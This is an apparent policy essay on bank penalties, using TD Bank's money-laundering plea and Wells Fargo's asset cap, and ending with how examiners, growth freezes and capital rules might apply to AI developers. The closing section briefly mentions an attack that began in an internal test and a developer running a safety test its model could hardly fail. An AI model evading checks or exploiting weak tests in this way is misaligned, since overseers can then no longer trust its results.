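The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to look for money laundering and report it. TD's American bank, the tenth largest in the country, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to break this law and to launder money. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, TD admitted that it had added no new rules between 2014 and 2022 to the software that flags suspicious transactions. From 2018 to April 2024, the software did not check 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. When an employee asked what "the bad guys" had to say about TD, a manager replied, "Easy target". Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

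The law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks an adequate program against money laundering. TD Bank's American parent company pleaded guilty to this offense. Toronto-Dominion Bank's *6-K Current report (foreign)*, a securities filing, shows how prosecutors calculated the fine.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| 3,590 days at $500,000 | $1,795,000,000 |
| Plus the profit from the offense | $723,098 |
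| Minus 20% for partial cooperation and repairs | $359,144,620 |
| Minus a credit for pay recovered from staff | $2,065,000 |
| Fine | $1,434,513,478 |

Federal sentencing guidelines suggested a fine of $300 million to $600 million, so charging by the day more than doubled the fine. The bank pleaded guilty to a single count of conspiracy and was liable for $500,000, the amount its parent owed for one day. The bank also forfeited $452 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024).

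Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024) lists the penalties from all four agencies: $1.89 billion from the Justice Department, $1.3 billion from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), $450 million from the OCC and $123.5 million from the Federal Reserve. These add up to about $3.8 billion, but some of TD's payments to one agency also counted toward another's penalty, which reduced the total to $3.09 billion.

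FinCEN can fine a bank for each day of a violation and for each suspicious transaction it fails to report. Daily fines at the maximum of $69,733, applied from 2012 to May 2024, would total about $315 million, well short of the $1.3 billion penalty. Fines for unreported transactions can reach $278,937 each, and FinCEN found thousands of these failures.

### Was it more than TD had saved?

The penalty equaled about 16 months of profit for TD's American bank, which earned $2.3 billion in 2023. The whole TD group earned C$4.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, about the same amount as the penalty.

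The penalty is harder to compare with what TD saved. The $723,098 in the plea agreement is less than two days' fine and clearly leaves out most of the savings. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) found that TD knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers" on these controls, but gave no dollar figure. The cost of repairing the controls gives some indication of the savings. TD spent $561 million on repairs in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). These sums include the cost of catching up after years of neglect, so an adequate program would probably have cost less.

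The penalty comes to about $315 million a year over the 3,590 days. If neglect saved TD $200 million a year, it was unprofitable only if the chance of the penalty was above 63%, or above 32% if the savings were $100 million a year.

In 2014, TD had little reason to think the chance was that high. The Justice Department had never before sought the maximum daily fine, and TD had paid only $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report $900 million of suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme. Its managers kept budgets flat. TD spent less on its American money laundering controls in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

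Pulp mills reduced their pollution when regulators fined a neighboring mill, but TD carried on as before after a competitor's punishment. In February 2018, another American bank settled charges that included failing to test whether its software missed suspicious transactions. A senior TD compliance executive assured colleagues that TD always compared such cases with its own program and that it ran these tests, but TD had largely stopped running them.

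### The limit on TD's size

The OCC added a sanction that would last until TD fixed its controls. The OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) says the order capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks at their September 2024 level. TD Bank Group (2024) put the limit at $434 billion and said it did not apply to the group's Canadian business or to TD Securities.

If TD misses its deadlines, the OCC can make it cut its assets by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7% for each further year it is late. TD needs the OCC's consent to open branches. Before it pays a dividend, its board must justify how much it is spending to fix its compliance problems. The Justice Department required an outside monitor for three years, and FinCEN required one for four.

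TD planned to cut its American assets by about 10% and spend $500 million a year on controls, according to Fortune (2024). Two years later it had not finished. Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, had warned in January 2023 that the agency would consider limiting banks' growth if they failed to fix known problems on time, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*.

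### Wells Fargo's seven years without growth

Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, or about three days' profit. In February 2018, after more scandals emerged, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets.

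Wells Fargo continued to pay penalties, including $1 billion in 2018 over car insurance and mortgage fees, $3 billion in 2020 over the fake accounts, and $3.7 billion in 2022 over mistreatment of borrowers and account holders. About $2 billion of the 2022 payment went to customers. A June 2025 letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed other penalties, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interests. Much of the conduct behind these penalties predated the limit on growth, so they don't show that the limit failed.

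The limit probably cost Wells Fargo more than all these penalties combined. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, an analysis by Risk.net, found that competitors' assets grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% from late 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo's barely changed. If it had matched the slowest of them, it would have gained about $360 billion in assets. Wells Fargo earns roughly 1% of its assets in a typical year, so by 2025 it was missing out on about $3.6 billion in profit a year. If the gap opened steadily, the lost profit totaled about $13 billion. In August 2020, Bloomberg estimated that the limit had already cost the bank about $4 billion. Either figure could be too high, because customers might have avoided a disgraced bank anyway, and Wells Fargo could give up its least profitable business first.

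The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025. Wells Fargo (2025) said it had met requirements to make its board more effective, improve its compliance and risk programs, and have a third party review the work. It had replaced four directors in 2018 and hired a chief executive from outside in 2019. By 2024 it employed about 10,000 more people in risk and control than in 2018 and spent about $2.5 billion more a year on that work. Other parts of the 2018 order stayed in force, according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

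With only one bank and no comparison, we can't be sure that the limit caused these changes, but it gave Wells Fargo a continuing reason to make them. Once a bank has paid a fine, all it gains by fixing the problem is a lower risk of another fine, whereas Wells Fargo lost money each year until it satisfied the regulator. Even so, the bank took seven years, which suggests that the repairs were very hard or that it didn't know what would be enough.

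### Do penalties change how banks behave?

Studies of many banks have had mixed results. Hannes Köster and Matthias Pelster's *Financial Penalties and Bank Performance* (2017) examined 671 penalties on 68 listed banks worldwide between 2007 and 2014. Banks with larger penalties had lower pre-tax profits, but the study found no relationship with after-tax profits, apparently because banks could deduct some of the payments. Share prices tended to rise when a bank announced a penalty, perhaps because investors had feared something worse. These findings suggest that many penalties were too small to worry the banks' owners, though they don't show how the banks behaved afterwards.

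In *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior* (2017), Manthos Delis, Panagiotis Staikouras and Chris Tsoumas studied how banks responded to American enforcement actions from 2000 to 2010. Banks generally reduced their risky assets and bad loans after regulators took action over their financial soundness, but they did not build up more capital. Many of these actions were orders to change specific practices, so the study is better evidence for supervision than for fines.

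However, Yener Altunbaş, John Thornton and Yurtsev Uymaz found in *Money Laundering and Bank Risk* (2021) that enforcement over money laundering was associated with higher risk among 960 listed American banks from 2004 to 2015. The penalties may not have caused the higher risk, since poor management could lead to both laundering and bad loans.

There is less evidence on repeat offending. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This is weak evidence that penalties fail to deter, because large companies have more chances to offend and nobody knows how many would have reoffended without the first penalty.

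Reputation seems to protect a bank's customers better than it protects strangers. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British penalties in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) and found that a company's market value fell, on average, by almost nine times the penalty. But the losses came from cases that harmed customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, share prices if anything rose slightly. The studies of polluters found similar results.

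### Shareholders pay, and managers mostly don't

A company's fine falls on its shareholders, many of whom bought their shares after the misconduct or knew nothing about it. The managers who cut the budget may have left with their bonuses. Regulators try to penalize these managers directly by recovering their pay, banning them from banking or prosecuting them.

TD recovered bonuses from its chief executive and others, and the Justice Department reduced the fine by the same amount, about $2 million, according to *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*. That was less than 0.1% of the total penalty. TD later cut 41 executives' pay by a total of about C$30 million, or about 0.7% of the penalty. Prosecutors charged no executives as part of the settlement, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea*. Two former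 mid-level employees received prison sentences in July 2026 (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*).

Wells Fargo's leaders lost much more. The bank took back about $69 million from its chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who ran its branches. The OCC later fined Stumpf $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. Tolstedt paid a $17 million fine. She also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

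The best evidence that personal liability works comes from the nineteenth century. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England bankers, who could lose their own wealth if their banks failed. New laws then protected wives' property, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks run by men who married after it, and so had less family wealth at risk, borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more money in the depression of the 1870s. The timing of the laws makes this a good natural experiment, but those bankers ran small local banks and understood their loans, while a modern executive may not know what thousands of employees are doing.

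The evidence for pay rules is weaker. In a laboratory experiment at the Bank of England, Qun Harris and colleagues (2018) found that people took less risk when they could lose a bonus after a bad result, but the effect weakened when they also had to hit a performance target to earn the bonus. The threat of losing a bonus could likewise have less effect on an AI executive who has to release a model by a certain date to earn it.

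Personal penalties can also discourage careful people from taking safety jobs, and they give managers a reason to avoid learning about problems. TD's compliance officer received regular reports showing that one criminal network was buying extraordinary numbers of bank checks. She told investigators she hadn't read the reports carefully because she assumed others were getting them too.

### How regulators guard against a bank's collapse

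A large bank can fail once in several decades and damage the whole economy. By then it is judgment-proof, so regulators mostly act beforehand.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital. The largest American banks need capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, with safer assets counted at less than their full value. A bank with $100 billion of assets on this measure needs at least $8 billion of capital, and its shareholders bear the first $8 billion of losses. The bank can lend this money out, so capital is much cheaper to hold than a bond, which would lock the money in an account. If capital runs low, regulators restrict the bank's growth and dividends, and they can close the bank before its capital is gone.

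*Bank Capital Redux* (2021), by Òscar Jordà and colleagues, compared 17 countries from 1870 to 2015. It found that banking systems with more capital were no less likely to have a crisis, but their economies recovered faster after one.

Regulators also keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. To test whether closer supervision helps, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in districts that have larger banks. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), they found that the banks with more supervision made safer loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or earning less.

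Examiners have to get the bank to act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, even though it met its capital requirements. TD's managers told the OCC in three successive years that they would introduce new rules for monitoring high-risk customers, but they never did. In 2021 they said they were monitoring the payment service Zelle, but the software flagged only customers who sent more than $9,000 or received more than $10,000 in five days. TD limited personal Zelle payments to $10,000 in 30 days, so almost nothing could trigger it.

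### What would these tools look like for an AI developer?

Resident examiners would be the cheapest to copy. Twenty of them at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, half the price of the precaution in the running example. They could see how a developer isolates its test agents, which California's attorney general is still trying to find out through subpoenas. Placing them at a developer that didn't need them would waste little money, though it would add to the risk of leaked secrets. Trusting examiners who couldn't recognize a bad test would be a worse mistake, because a developer could run a required safety test that its model could hardly fail, much as TD monitored Zelle.

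A limit on growth would be far more powerful. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $8.2 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026 and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If a regulator had frozen revenue at the earlier level, and 25% of the lost revenue would have been profit, the freeze would have cost Anthropic about $2.2 billion in three months, or more than $20 million a day. A developer that could end such a freeze by taking the $20 million precaution would do so at once.

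At that rate, a wrongful freeze would cost the developer almost $9 billion a year, and customers would lose a product they wanted. A permanent freeze would be worth that much only if it cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion harm by about 17 percentage points. Freezing one developer could also send its customers to a less careful rival. A freeze makes more sense as a temporary sanction for developers that ignore a known and serious problem, with written conditions for ending it and a quick appeal.

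The regulator would also have to choose what to limit. Regulators can limit a bank's assets, which appear in its accounts every quarter. Limiting an AI developer's revenue or users, however, would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. A limit on the computing power used for training and testing would address that risk more directly, but it would become less restrictive as training became more efficient. Requiring permission to release the next model would be simpler. In the earlier illustration, a month's delay costs a developer with $50 billion in revenue about $52 million. That is still a strong incentive, and the developer would lose much less if the regulator were wrong.

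A capital requirement is the bank measure that would transfer least well to AI developers. Bank capital absorbs a bank's own loan losses, which often build up over months. An AI catastrophe could harm outsiders overnight and wipe out much of the developer's value, so a useful rule would count only cash and other assets that would keep their value afterward. Holding $20 billion in such assets would cost about $1 billion a year, as with the cash bond, and would shut out most small developers even if their models were fairly safe.

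The outcome would also depend on how the regulator treated a developer's contracts. Anthropic's $122 billion in cash and short-term investments would satisfy a $20 billion requirement. If the regulator first subtracted from that the $441 billion of computing contracts that Anthropic can't cancel, the company would fall more than $300 billion short.
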